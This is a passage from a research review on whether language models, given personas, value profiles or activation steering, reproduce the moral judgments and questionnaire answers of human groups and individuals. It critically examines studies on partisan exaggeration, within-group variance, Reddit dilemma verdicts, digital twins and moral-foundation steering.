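A model can get the direction of a group difference right but make the difference too large. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to predict the MFQ answers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared the predictions with answers from 919 people. They measured exaggeration with a number γ, defined by

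predicted Republican average = R + γ × (R − D),

where R and D are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. A γ of 0 means the prediction is correct, and a positive γ means that it overshoots in the direction that distinguishes Republicans from Democrats. The last column of the table applies each γ to an invented foundation on which Democrats average 2.0 and Republicans 3.0.

| Model | γ, average | Predicted Republican score |
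|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.45 | 3.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 3.27 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.33 | 2.67 |

If GPT-4 also placed Democrats 0.6 points too low, it would predict a gap of 2.2 points, more than twice the real one. γ varied widely around its average, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2.2. For Republicans, the exaggeration was strongest on loyalty and authority and slight on care and purity. Llama 3 8B was the exception, underestimating Republicans on all three binding foundations.

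Jeoung and colleagues attribute the pattern to the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge a group by whatever sets it apart from other groups. To reduce it, they explained the heuristic to the model and asked it to revise its answer. This lowered GPT-4's score on their index of stereotyping from 157 to 18. The real answers scored 23. But the index depends only on the answer that most distinguishes the two parties, so it can fall without the predicted averages becoming more accurate.

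Models exaggerate the differences between parties, but national personas barely change their answers. This could be because the tasks differ. A model asked what Republicans think may describe what is distinctive about them, whereas one told "You are from China" may answer much as it usually does. Another possible reason is that English text often discusses American parties and often presents them as opposites.

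### Too little variation within a group

Real groups contain people who disagree, but repeated runs of one persona may all give nearly the same answer. Abdulhai and colleagues note that models trained with human feedback answer the MFQ so confidently that the spread of their answers no longer resembles the human spread. In Münker's study, 13 of the 36 items produced no test result for Llama 3.3 70B. Münker attributes this to answers that hardly varied in the main text, but to too few valid answers in a note to the table.

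A model that produces too little variation within a group makes the group look like a stereotype, even when its average is correct. Suppose conservatives average 0.5 points higher than liberals on loyalty, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8. If we pick one person at random from each group, the conservative has the higher score about 67 percent of the time. Suppose a model reproduces both averages exactly, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The simulated conservative then has the higher score 96 percent of the time. A researcher who used these simulated people would conclude that a person's politics almost determines how much they value loyalty.

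Using more varied personas might fix this, though averaging more runs can't. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) created one persona for each of 93,312 combinations of ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, trust and national pride. When a model answered World Values Survey questions as these personas, the spread of its answers broadly followed that of human groups defined by continent, education and type of residential area.

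This result is more encouraging than those from brief national personas, but it doesn't extend to moral foundations. Greco and colleagues compared the personas' MFQ-2 scores with scores that a language model had assigned to the cultural variables, not with the answers of real people. Agreement would show that models consistently associate national pride with loyalty, for example, but not how strongly the two are correlated in any country. To simulate a particular country, a researcher would also have to know how common each combination is there.

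Studies may disagree about how much personas matter because the personas differ in detail. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, assigned randomized personas and found that answers about harm avoidance and fairness stayed skewed in one direction. But *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that some personas changed MFQ profiles a great deal. One raised authority and purity, and another lowered every foundation, although these examples were chosen for their large effects. A description of someone as devout and patriotic already states much of what the questionnaire measures, whereas a model given only a country's name has to supply the values itself. Large changes under detailed personas therefore show that a model can follow a description, but not that it can accurately report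 what people in a group believe.

### Why a correct average doesn't guarantee correct verdicts

A model could reproduce a group's average questionnaire answers without having learned how its members judge cases. The MFQ and its best-known results are widely available online, and Abdulhai and colleagues say that GPT-3's training data may have included people's answers to it. A model that has learned that conservatives score higher on loyalty could adjust its ratings of the loyalty items when told to answer as a conservative, yet judge a disloyal employee as it would without that instruction.

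Different answers can also produce the same average, as they did for Anna and the devout man who shared her purity score. A model might match a religious community's purity score by rating disgust too high and chastity too low. It would then probably judge the morgue employee who eats pizza off a corpse more harshly than the community would. Comparing individual items, as Haslett and colleagues did, would reveal an error that comparing foundation scores would miss.

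In Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiments, the American left and right differed more over MFQ items than over vignettes. So if a model matched both sides' MFQ answers perfectly and carried the same differences over to concrete wrongs, its simulated liberals and conservatives would disagree about those wrongs more than real ones do.

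## Whether a model given a value profile reproduces a group's verdicts

Researchers can give a model a value profile, ask it about the same case many times, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of the group's. The distributional match is how closely the two spreads agree.

### Scoring a simulated group

When the only possible verdicts are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a simple score is

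gap = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of model runs that answer "acceptable"|.

Suppose 55 percent of people find an act acceptable and 45 percent don't. A model that always answers "acceptable" matches the majority but misses the group's split by 45 points, while flipping a fair coin, which ignores the case entirely, misses by only 5 points before sampling error. A method can therefore improve its score on divided cases just by making the model's answers more random.

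Sampling error matters because both shares come from a limited number of answers. If n people and n model runs each have the same underlying probability p of answering "acceptable", the expected gap is about

0.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

With 32 answers on each side and an even split, sampling error alone produces an expected gap of 10 points. No model could do much better, except by luck. The table shows the expected gap for three strategies in cases with different majorities. Only the third includes sampling error.

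| Size of the majority | Always give the majority verdict | Answer "acceptable" exactly half the time | Know the true share, 32 answers per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| 65% | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| 75% | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| 85% | 15 | 35 | 7 |
| 95% | 5 | 45 | 4 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 8 |

A small gap also doesn't show that a model can tell groups apart. If 70 percent of liberals and 60 percent of conservatives accept an act, a model that gives 65 percent for both misses each group by only 5 points. Four comparisons help show whether a profile did any work:

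- Shuffled profiles. Researchers give the model profiles that belong to other groups, topics or people. If the gap stays the same, the content of the profiles didn't matter.
- A bare political label. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o judged people in moral dilemmas most harshly when it had an authoritarian-right persona and more leniently when it had a libertarian-left one. A profile with five or six scores should beat a label of two or three words.
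- The average human answer. Predicting the same answer for everyone who judges a case uses no information about who is judging. A profile that can't beat this prediction adds little.
- Agreement person by person. A model could reproduce a 55–45 split exactly and still assign "acceptable" to the wrong people.

### Value profiles for Reddit dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models are trained on a lot of Reddit text and tend to side with the narrator, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each story still resembled a post from the forum, and kept the 7.2 percent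 that it never flagged.

That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma. Each judgment has a verdict and a written reason. In one dilemma, a parent of two can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. One commenter thinks the parent is wrong because family comes first, and another sides with the parent because the parent has a greater obligation to the children.

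Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The team also tried two kinds of persona. One had a randomly sampled age and gender, and the other had an age, gender and political leaning inferred from a real commenter's Reddit activity. A "council" drew its answers from several models. The table shows the average gap in percentage points for some of these methods.

| Method | Gap, temperature 0 | Gap, temperature 1 |
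|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 25 |
| o1 | 29 | 23 |
| Persona, sampled age and gender | 34 | 29 |
| Persona, inferred age, gender and politics | 33 | 27 |
| Council of models | 29 | 22 |

Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, improved all 13 methods the team tested, by 3 to 12 points. This change gave the models no information about people's values, so added randomness improves this score in practice. The models did well when people largely agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the council missed by about 30 points and the GPT models by about 34, often because they kept giving the same verdict.

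To make the models' answers vary more like people's, Russo and colleagues built value profiles from the written reasons that people and models had given. A language model extracted 3,783 different value expressions from these reasons. Clustering software, GPT-4o-mini and five human annotators reduced them to 60 values, including autonomy, loyalty, child welfare and punctuality. People drew on a wider range of values. Their ten most common values made up 35.2 percent of their mentions, compared with 81.6 percent for the models' ten most common.

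The team then generated profiles for each topic from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. The average share for each value was its overall frequency in people's reasons, such as 5.5 percent for autonomy. The parameter α set how far a topic's shares could vary from those averages. For every model run, the team sampled a new profile from the topic's shares, with weights on a few prominent values. The team gave the model these weights in the prompt and instructed it to base its judgment entirely on them. In the graduate school dilemma, the profile for one run might put more weight on family and compassion, and the profile for another might put more on responsibility and child welfare.

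With these profiles, the average gap fell from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas.

### Whether the profiles' content made the difference

The value frequencies came partly from reasons people had given about the same dilemmas, so the profiles could have contained information about the answers. Any leak was probably small, since a profile describes a whole topic and doesn't include verdicts. Russo and colleagues also tested 300 new dilemmas, a check that the 2025 preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* lacked. The gap on these dilemmas fell from 24 points to 11, so most of the improvement carried over to new cases from the same forum.

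The 5-point gap on divided dilemmas is harder to explain, because it is smaller than sampling error alone would produce on average. If a model's chance of answering "acceptable" matched the recorded human share exactly, the share across 32 runs would still differ from it by about 7 points on average in an evenly split case. If the model's chance instead matched the underlying opinion of the forum's users, the average difference would be about 10 points, because the 32 people are a sample too.

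The team could have got a 5-point gap by averaging over more runs. It repeated one experiment ten times with different random seeds, and pooling ten rounds before calculating the gap would remove most of the model's sampling error. But then a model that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time would also miss by about 5 points on dilemmas with majorities between 50 and 60 percent. Without knowing how the team calculated the figure, we can't tell whether the model followed people's views on these dilemmas or just split its answers evenly.

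The 8-point average is more impressive, because flipping a coin would average 25. To get 8, the model had to give mixed verdicts on divided dilemmas and mostly one-sided verdicts on clear ones. Value profiles could produce this pattern because nearly every value favors the same verdict in a clear case, while different values favor different verdicts in a divided one.

Irrelevant profiles could produce the same pattern, however. Suppose a model has a leaning L on each case and answers "acceptable" when L plus some random noise is above 0. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

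share of "acceptable" answers = Φ(L / σ).

In this invented example, L is 0.2 for a close case and 2 for a clear one. With a σ of 0.1, the model answers "acceptable" 98 percent of the time in the close case and practically always in the clear one. If extra text in the prompt raises σ to 1, those shares fall to 58 and 98 percent. If people split 55–45 on the close case and 95–5 on the clear one, the gap between the model and people shrinks from 43 points to 3 on the first and from 5 to 3 on the second, even though the extra text has nothing to do with anyone's values.

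Shuffling the profiles between topics, so that a dilemma about money gets values typical of dilemmas about friendship, would help separate the two explanations. So would prompts with random weights on the 60 values. Russo and colleagues report neither control. Their persona results are a partial substitute. Personas also varied from run to run but didn't beat the council, so varying the prompt is not enough by itself. But a persona's age and gender may change a model's verdicts less than an instruction to judge entirely by family and compassion does.

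The team's test of α also suggests that randomness mattered. The smaller α is, the more the topics' shares vary around the overall frequencies.

| α | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 14.2 |

If the reasons people gave about each topic had determined its profile, α should hardly have mattered. Even with 50 topics, each would have about 1,000 written reasons, and raising α from 10 to 50 would increase the weight of the overall frequencies only from about 1 to 5 percent. But the gap rose by 6 points. This suggests that the topics' shares were largely random draws around the overall frequencies, and that α controlled how much they varied. The team also chose the best α on the same dilemmas it used to report the result, so 8 points is somewhat optimistic, and the 11 points on new dilemmas are a better estimate.

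The study also covers only one group, the forum's commenters, so it can't show whether a model would give different verdicts for two groups with different values. Getting those different verdicts is the main reason for giving a model a profile.

### Profiles built from moral foundations

Russo and colleagues repeated the procedure with six moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty) in place of the 60 values. In one version, GPT-4 assigned each of the 60 values to a foundation. In the other, the team scored the written reasons using a dictionary that rates how likely each of more than 3,000 words is to express each foundation. Neither version improved on the existing methods. The paper gives no figures for either version, so it is unclear how far they fell short.

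The team concludes that the 60 values guide a model better because they are more specific. This is plausible, since knowing that someone cares about child welfare is more useful in the graduate school dilemma than knowing that they value care. The explanation also fits the Dutch results on concern for animals and meat substitutes.

But we can't infer much about questionnaire profiles from this result, because nobody in the study completed the MFQ. The foundation profiles summarize words that people used to justify verdicts, and such words can be misleading. A commenter who writes that a daughter "betrayed" her mother by moving away may be defending the mother or mocking her. GPT-4 also had to assign values such as punctuality, creativity and privacy to one of six foundations, though they don't clearly belong to any. And because the shares add up to 1, these profiles, unlike MFQ profiles,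 can't show that someone cares intensely about every foundation.

Six foundations also allow less variation between profiles than 60 values do. If each profile emphasizes three, there are only 20 possible sets of foundations, compared with 34,220 sets of values. If variation caused much of the original improvement, the foundation profiles might have failed because they were too similar to each other, not because moral foundations predict verdicts poorly.

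### One-sentence descriptions of a person's values

Other researchers describe a value to the model in words and check whether its behavior changes as it would in people. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, did this with Schwartz's ten basic values. For power, they asked the model to imagine being someone who greatly values power, including social status and control over people and resources. They then gave seven models Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire and five measures of behavior or personality, repeating each prompt 100 times.

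The team mixed the answers from the ten prompts into simulated populations. Research suggests that about 53 percent of people have no single dominant value, so in one version, unprompted runs of the model made up that share of the population. The team calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behavior in these populations and compared the results with published correlations for people. The final score is the correlation between the two sets, where 1 means the model reproduced the human pattern perfectly.

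| Measure | Human comparison group | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping money or giving it to a partner and a charity | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Frequency of 85 everyday behaviors | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five personality traits | 246 Israeli psychology students | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Likelihood of donating to nine types of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
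| Helping and sharing | 585 young Italian adults | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

The models picked up much of how values relate to behavior. But the score depends only on the pattern of the correlations, not on their size. Suppose three values correlate with donating at 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in people, and at 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4 in the simulation. The score would be a perfect 1, although the simulated people follow their values far more closely than real people do. The simulation probably exaggerates the correlations, because most simulated people with a value prompt have one overwhelming value.

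The mix of values in the simulated population also hardly affected the behavior results. The average score was 0.60 when the mix followed human data and 0.61 when all ten values were equally common. Because the score barely changes with the mix, it can't show that a model has reproduced a particular population.

Some of the match may come from similar wording. The benevolence prompt describes a helpful person, and respondents to the helping and sharing scale report how often they help others. The significance tests also overstate the evidence. Yehudai and colleagues resampled the model's answers 100 times and tested the average of the 100 scores against zero, as if each resample were new evidence. More resampling would make almost any positive score significant. The human figures for the charity game are also noisy because they come from only 46 students, and the test doesn't account for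 that noise.

One of the team's experiments came closer to using a questionnaire profile by giving the model a completed values questionnaire instead of a one-sentence description. The average score fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Qwen3 235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17, but Llama 3 70B dropped only from 0.63 to 0.61, and GPT-OSS 120B did slightly better with the questionnaire. A model with a dominant value had filled in the questionnaires, so the answers were probably simpler than real people's. Still, some models can evidently infer a person's outlook from a list of ratings, while others need it described in words.

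*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with moral foundations. In the study, 12 models answered the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to 10. Before the test, the prompt showed the model agreeing or disagreeing with all the MFQ items for one foundation. In another version, the prompt described the model as strongly endorsing or rejecting the foundation. The table shows how far endorsement moved the average model compared with rejection. Positive numbers mean movement to the economic right or toward social authoritarianism.

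| Foundation | Economic, MFQ answers | Social, MFQ answers | Economic, description | Social, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −7.3 | −5.5 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −6.5 | −4.3 |
| Loyalty | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Authority | 2.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Purity | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The directions fit moral foundations theory, and on the social axis the description always moved the models further than the questionnaire answers did. But the study compares extreme profiles that hardly anyone has. A model told to reject every care item may answer like a villain instead of like someone with a fairly low care score. Yuan and colleagues don't compare the shifts with real people's answers. Among the British adults who took the Moral Foundations Conflict Task, MFQ authority scores were about twice as closely related to conservatism as care scores were, but in the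 models, care moved political positions about as far as authority did. Care may therefore matter more to political positions in the models than in people.

Profiles with several foundations have produced mixed results in small models. For the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, Lekkerkerker (2026) set each of six foundations to "high" or "low", which gives 64 profiles, and prompted three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for their view of a value and then for a choice of action in 616 scenarios. In Qwen, 45 of the 64 profiles reduced contradictions between the two answers, compared with only 13 in Llama and 16 in Gemma. The thesis tests whether each model's answers are consistent with each other, so it can't show whether the models' actions resemble those of people with the same profiles.

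### Predicting particular people

None of these studies compared a model's answers with those of the person whose values it was supposed to have. Studies of "digital twins" do, though mostly on questions that aren't about morality. A digital twin is a model that is given detailed information about one real person and is meant to answer as they would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins of 1,784 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and demographics. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as politics, privacy and perceptions of fairness. The twins' accuracy is 1 minus their average error, measured as a fraction of the answer scale.

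Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzed 133 of these outcomes after subtracting each question's average human answer from both the people's answers and the model's predictions. In the weighted-sum model, this removes b_j, the part of a rating that depends only on the case, and leaves how each person differs from others on the same question. The last column of the table gives the share of these differences that the predictions explain.

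| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people | Explained differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| Demographics, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 | 4.4% |

Measured by accuracy, the full record adds almost nothing to demographics, and even random answers score 0.629. The other two columns show a small benefit. When Ahn and colleagues gave each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the explained share fell from 4.4 percent to less than 0.04 percent. This shuffled-profile control shows that the twins used information about the particular person.

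In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting that each participant would give the others' average answer still scored 1.1 to 2.9 points higher than the model on a 100-point accuracy scale. They also reviewed 52 studies that applied such model predictions. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported the average-answer baseline.

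The twins' weak results aren't mainly due to people answering at random. When participants in one dataset answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 percent of the variance in their differences from the average persisted. Most of that variance came from question-specific differences, such as liking jazz or disliking cilantro more than most people do, and the model recovered about a tenth of it. With the full record, the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less than the 4.4 percent that GPT-4.1 did.

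The model also failed to use some of the information in the records. An ordinary regression on the same records explained 9 percent, but the regression, unlike the model, could learn from other participants' answers to each question. That 9 percent is close to the roughly 10 percent that a foundation profile explains in ratings of a typical vignette. A few general facts about a person seem to leave most of their particular answers unexplained, whatever the prediction method.

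Policy questions were an exception. In the dataset with repeated answers, the question-specific signal the model recovered accounted for 13.4 percent of the differences between people on ten items about support for policies, but only 0.4 percent on 29 other items. The personas included each person's party and ideology, which may explain much of this gap. Comparison with a political label is therefore especially important when a study gives a model moral profiles and tests it on policy disputes.

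A model can match a group's answers well even when it gets individuals wrong. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models the survey histories of members of a long-running panel and tested them on the same people's later answers. These personas improved the match to the spread of human answers, especially on questions related to stable traits and values, but were still limited in predicting individuals' answers.

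### Real people's values in advice

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave models the value profiles of real people. They chose 152 varied profiles from those of 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures 19 values. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave advice on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict.

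Their best prompt didn't contain the whole profile. A classifier first rated how relevant each value v was to the dilemma, with r_v equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied this by u_v, the importance of the value to the person compared with their average:

s_v = u_v × r_v.

This is the same product of personal weight and case engagement as in the weighted-sum model. The researchers prompted the language model to emphasize the two values with the highest products. The prompt also listed up to two relevant values that the person cared less about. Another model then rated how strongly the advice expressed each value, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the person's priorities.

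| Information in the prompt | Rank correlation with the person's priorities |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.13 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 |
| Values selected for the dilemma | 0.37 |

Adding the value profile helped, but adding demographic labels, including politics, did not. Selecting the relevant values helped further, so part of the difficulty for models seems to be working out which of a person's values a case involves. The conditions ranked in the same order with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

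But the test is partly circular, because the rater looks for the same values that the prompt names. Human readers noticed a smaller change, rating the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 in personalized advice and 4.44 in ordinary advice on a scale from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also state that they aren't trying to predict what people would choose. A person who values security might still take a risky job, so advice can express someone's values accurately without matching their decision.

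### The missing test with questionnaire scores

A limited search found no study that gives a model real people's MFQ or MFQ-2 scores and compares its verdicts on cases with theirs. Data suitable for such a comparison exist in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), for which 4,309 people in 21 countries completed the MFQ-2 and rated how offensive particular texts were. Offensiveness isn't the same as moral wrongness, but each rating is a judgment of a specific case by a person with a known profile.

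A researcher could give a model one person's six scores and a text, ask how that person would rate the text, and repeat this for everyone. As in the tests on people, the researcher should calculate the correlation between predicted and real ratings separately for each text. For the shuffled control, the researcher would replace each person's scores with those of someone else from the same country. Otherwise, a model could do well just by guessing the country from the scores.

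The researcher should also fit an ordinary regression to some participants' scores and ratings and test it on the others, to show how well the scores can predict ratings. If the scores explain about 10 percent of the variance, as they do for a typical vignette, the regression's predictions will correlate with real ratings at only about 0.32. A language model that reached 0.32 would be using the profile about as well as the regression, even though most of the variance in ratings would remain unexplained.

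A final check is whether the model exaggerates differences between groups, as many models do when they estimate the views of Democrats and Republicans. For example, the model might predict that Ben will rate a text 2 points more offensive than Anna will. If people with profiles like Ben's rate it only half a point higher on average than people with profiles like Anna's, the model has the direction right but overstates the difference fourfold.

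## Fine-tuning and activation steering toward a profile

Researchers can prompt a model to value loyalty, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or fine-tune it, which alters its weights. Activation steering is a third method. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The researcher leaves the weights and the prompt alone and adds another list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

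h′ = h + α × v.

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction meant to represent loyalty, and α sets the strength and sign of the steering.

### Why a changed model might judge new cases differently

A prompt such as "You care deeply about loyalty" closely resembles the MFQ's loyalty items, so a model can raise its loyalty score just by agreeing with the prompt. Fine-tuning or activation steering could carry over better to new cases if it changes whatever the model uses to recognize disloyalty both in a general principle and in a story about an employee who jokes with competitors.

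The profile could also carry over worse to concrete cases. Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers may teach a model only which number to give to a certain kind of item. In the weighted-sum model, caring more about loyalty makes disloyal acts seem worse but doesn't change the rating of the man who drinks coffee with a stirring spoon. Steering, however, adds the same α × v in both cases. If the rest of the model were linear, both ratings would rise by the same amount, which would be general harshness rather than concern for loyalty. Real models aren't linear, so the same addition can change some ratings more than others. To tell whether steering has made a model more concerned about loyalty or just harsher, researchers have to measure how it changes ratings of several kinds of wrongs.

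### Separate directions with a shared part

Steering one foundation at a time works only if the model represents the foundations differently. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for such differences in three OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. For each of six foundations, including liberty, the study used 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral. It trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on 32 of the pairs to find the direction in the activations that best separated moral from neutral sentences.

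Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. In the smallest model, the average similarity was 0.26 between the foundations' directions and 0.013 between those of six nonmoral concepts, such as tense and topic. The foundations' directions are therefore distinct but share a component. Reblitz-Richardson describes this component as moral but acknowledges that it could reflect emotional charge, which the nonmoral comparison did not rule out.

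The common component could cause unwanted shifts. The care and loyalty directions have a similarity of 0.26, so pushing a model one unit along the care direction also moves it 0.26 units along the loyalty direction, unless the researcher first removes what they share.

The directions didn't divide into individualizing and binding groups. This is weak evidence against the division, because six foundations can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, too few for the test to reach statistical significance. Care and purity were the most consistent pair, grouping together in 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers.

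The study also covered 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. On average, the directions for the two foundations involved accounted for only about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4 percent for two unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral conflict itself. But each dilemma probe was trained on only about 16 pairs of texts in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so noise or subject matter could account for much of the remaining 88 percent. The study did not measure the models' verdicts.

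### Steering one foundation at a time

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) went on to steer 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

The team started from the vignettes by Clifford and colleagues and had GPT-5-mini write more in the same style, for a total of 1,325. Each of five foundations had 216 to 242 vignettes, and another 216 described harmless breaches of social norms. Thirty-nine raters scored wrongness on a five-point scale, and the original vignettes averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31. To find the loyalty direction at a given layer, the team averaged the model's activations at the end of each loyalty vignette and subtracted the average for the social-norm vignettes.

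The directions carry over from vignettes to ordinary writing, but not strongly. The test used Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In the median base model, a post about authority scored higher on the authority direction than a nonmoral post about 61 percent of the time. For loyalty, the figure was 56 percent, not much better than chance.

The team then added each direction to the model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2, at strengths from −20 to +20 percent of the activations' usual size. They calculated each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the numbers 1 to 5. The matching foundation score rose almost linearly with strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

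The effect of steering can be linear but very small. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope is 1.42, so the strongest steering raises a score by 1.42 × 0.20, or 0.28 points. Steering of the same strength adds 0.52 points in the instruction-trained Mistral 7B, but only 0.03 in its base version. In the instruction-trained Llama model, steering of equal strength moved the care score most and the authority score less than a fifth as much.

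The 68 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Small pushes in any direction tend to have roughly linear effects, and the team searched every layer for the one where the score rose most. A random direction might therefore pass the same test in many models, but Yu and colleagues don't report testing random directions.

They also report only the score that each direction was meant to change, so any unwanted shifts in other foundations are unknown. Such shifts seem likely between loyalty and authority. When the team computed directions to tell one foundation from another, the directions did not separate Reddit posts about loyalty well from posts about authority in any of the 14 models. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care, which conflicts with classing care and fairness as individualizing foundations and authority as a binding one.

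General ability declined less. Across the 11 models tested, the steering used in the experiment lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 2.25 percentage points.

The team ran two further tests on models steered along the difference between care and authority. One used a 21-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Steering toward care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity, and it did so in 43 of 56 cases. But most of the changes were tiny. In 42 cases, even the strongest steering changed the score by less than 0.05 points.

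The other test was a single question about political views, answered on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Pushing the models toward care made only four of the 14 more liberal. Six became slightly more conservative, and four did not change.

These tests don't show whether steering changed the models' judgments of cases, because Yu and colleagues used the vignettes only to find the directions and didn't ask the steered models to rate them. The experiment does connect cases with principles, since directions computed from concrete wrongs changed agreement with general statements. But someone who sets a model's profile to get realistic verdicts needs evidence that changing the profile also changes judgments of concrete cases.

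### Steering toward Norwegian averages

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, compared steering with prompting against the scores of a real group, 1,282 Norwegians. Three of their six models failed an attention check, sometimes with flat profiles that looked close to the human average. The researchers measured closeness with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

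d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the model's profile, μ is the average Norwegian profile, and Σ describes how Norwegians' scores vary and correlate. A gap counts for less on a foundation where Norwegians themselves differ widely.

Prompting the three attentive models with a short description of a Norwegian survey respondent brought their profiles 44 to 77 percent closer to the average. Gemma 4's distance, for example, fell from 3.65 to 2.05. Steering with a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts flattened the whole profile instead. A direction averaged over hundreds of vignettes might do better, so this result is stronger evidence against the simple version of steering than against steering in general.

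For comparison, with five foundations, individual Norwegians have an average d² of about 5, so Gemma was already closer to the Norwegian average than a typical respondent is. Yet its care score was 33.0 on a scale from 6 to 36, while the Norwegian average was 26.7. The study used only the questionnaire, so it can't show whether the prompted models would judge cases as Norwegians do.

### Prompted and built-in values

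Whether a prompted profile carries over to concrete cases may depend on whether the prompt activates the same internal mechanisms as the values a model acquired in training. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared prompted and built-in expression of Schwartz's ten values. They collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. Models then answered these questions with no special instruction or with an instruction to prioritize a value. For each value and condition, the researchers subtracted the average activation in answers that didn't express the value from the average in answers that did. This gave each value a built-in direction, from answers without the instruction, and a prompted direction, from answers with it.

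The two directions for a value partly overlapped. To see what was unique to each, the team removed its overlap with the other and steered with what remained. The next table shows the average change for Qwen2.5 7B in English. The model answered the same values questionnaire both by choosing ratings and by writing free text, which GPT-4o scored.

| Direction added | Ratings, 1–6 | Free text, 0–10 |
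|---|---|---|
| Built-in | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Built-in, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

Steering with the full directions moved the ratings by 37 to 49 percent of the scale's range, but the free-text scores by only 10 to 11 percent. The team had chosen the layer and strength that worked well on the questionnaire, which probably favored the ratings. Even so, steering can change a model's questionnaire scores a lot while changing what it writes about the same items much less. The part of the directions unique to prompting also moved the ratings far more than the part unique to built-in values did, but this was not true of the free-text scores.

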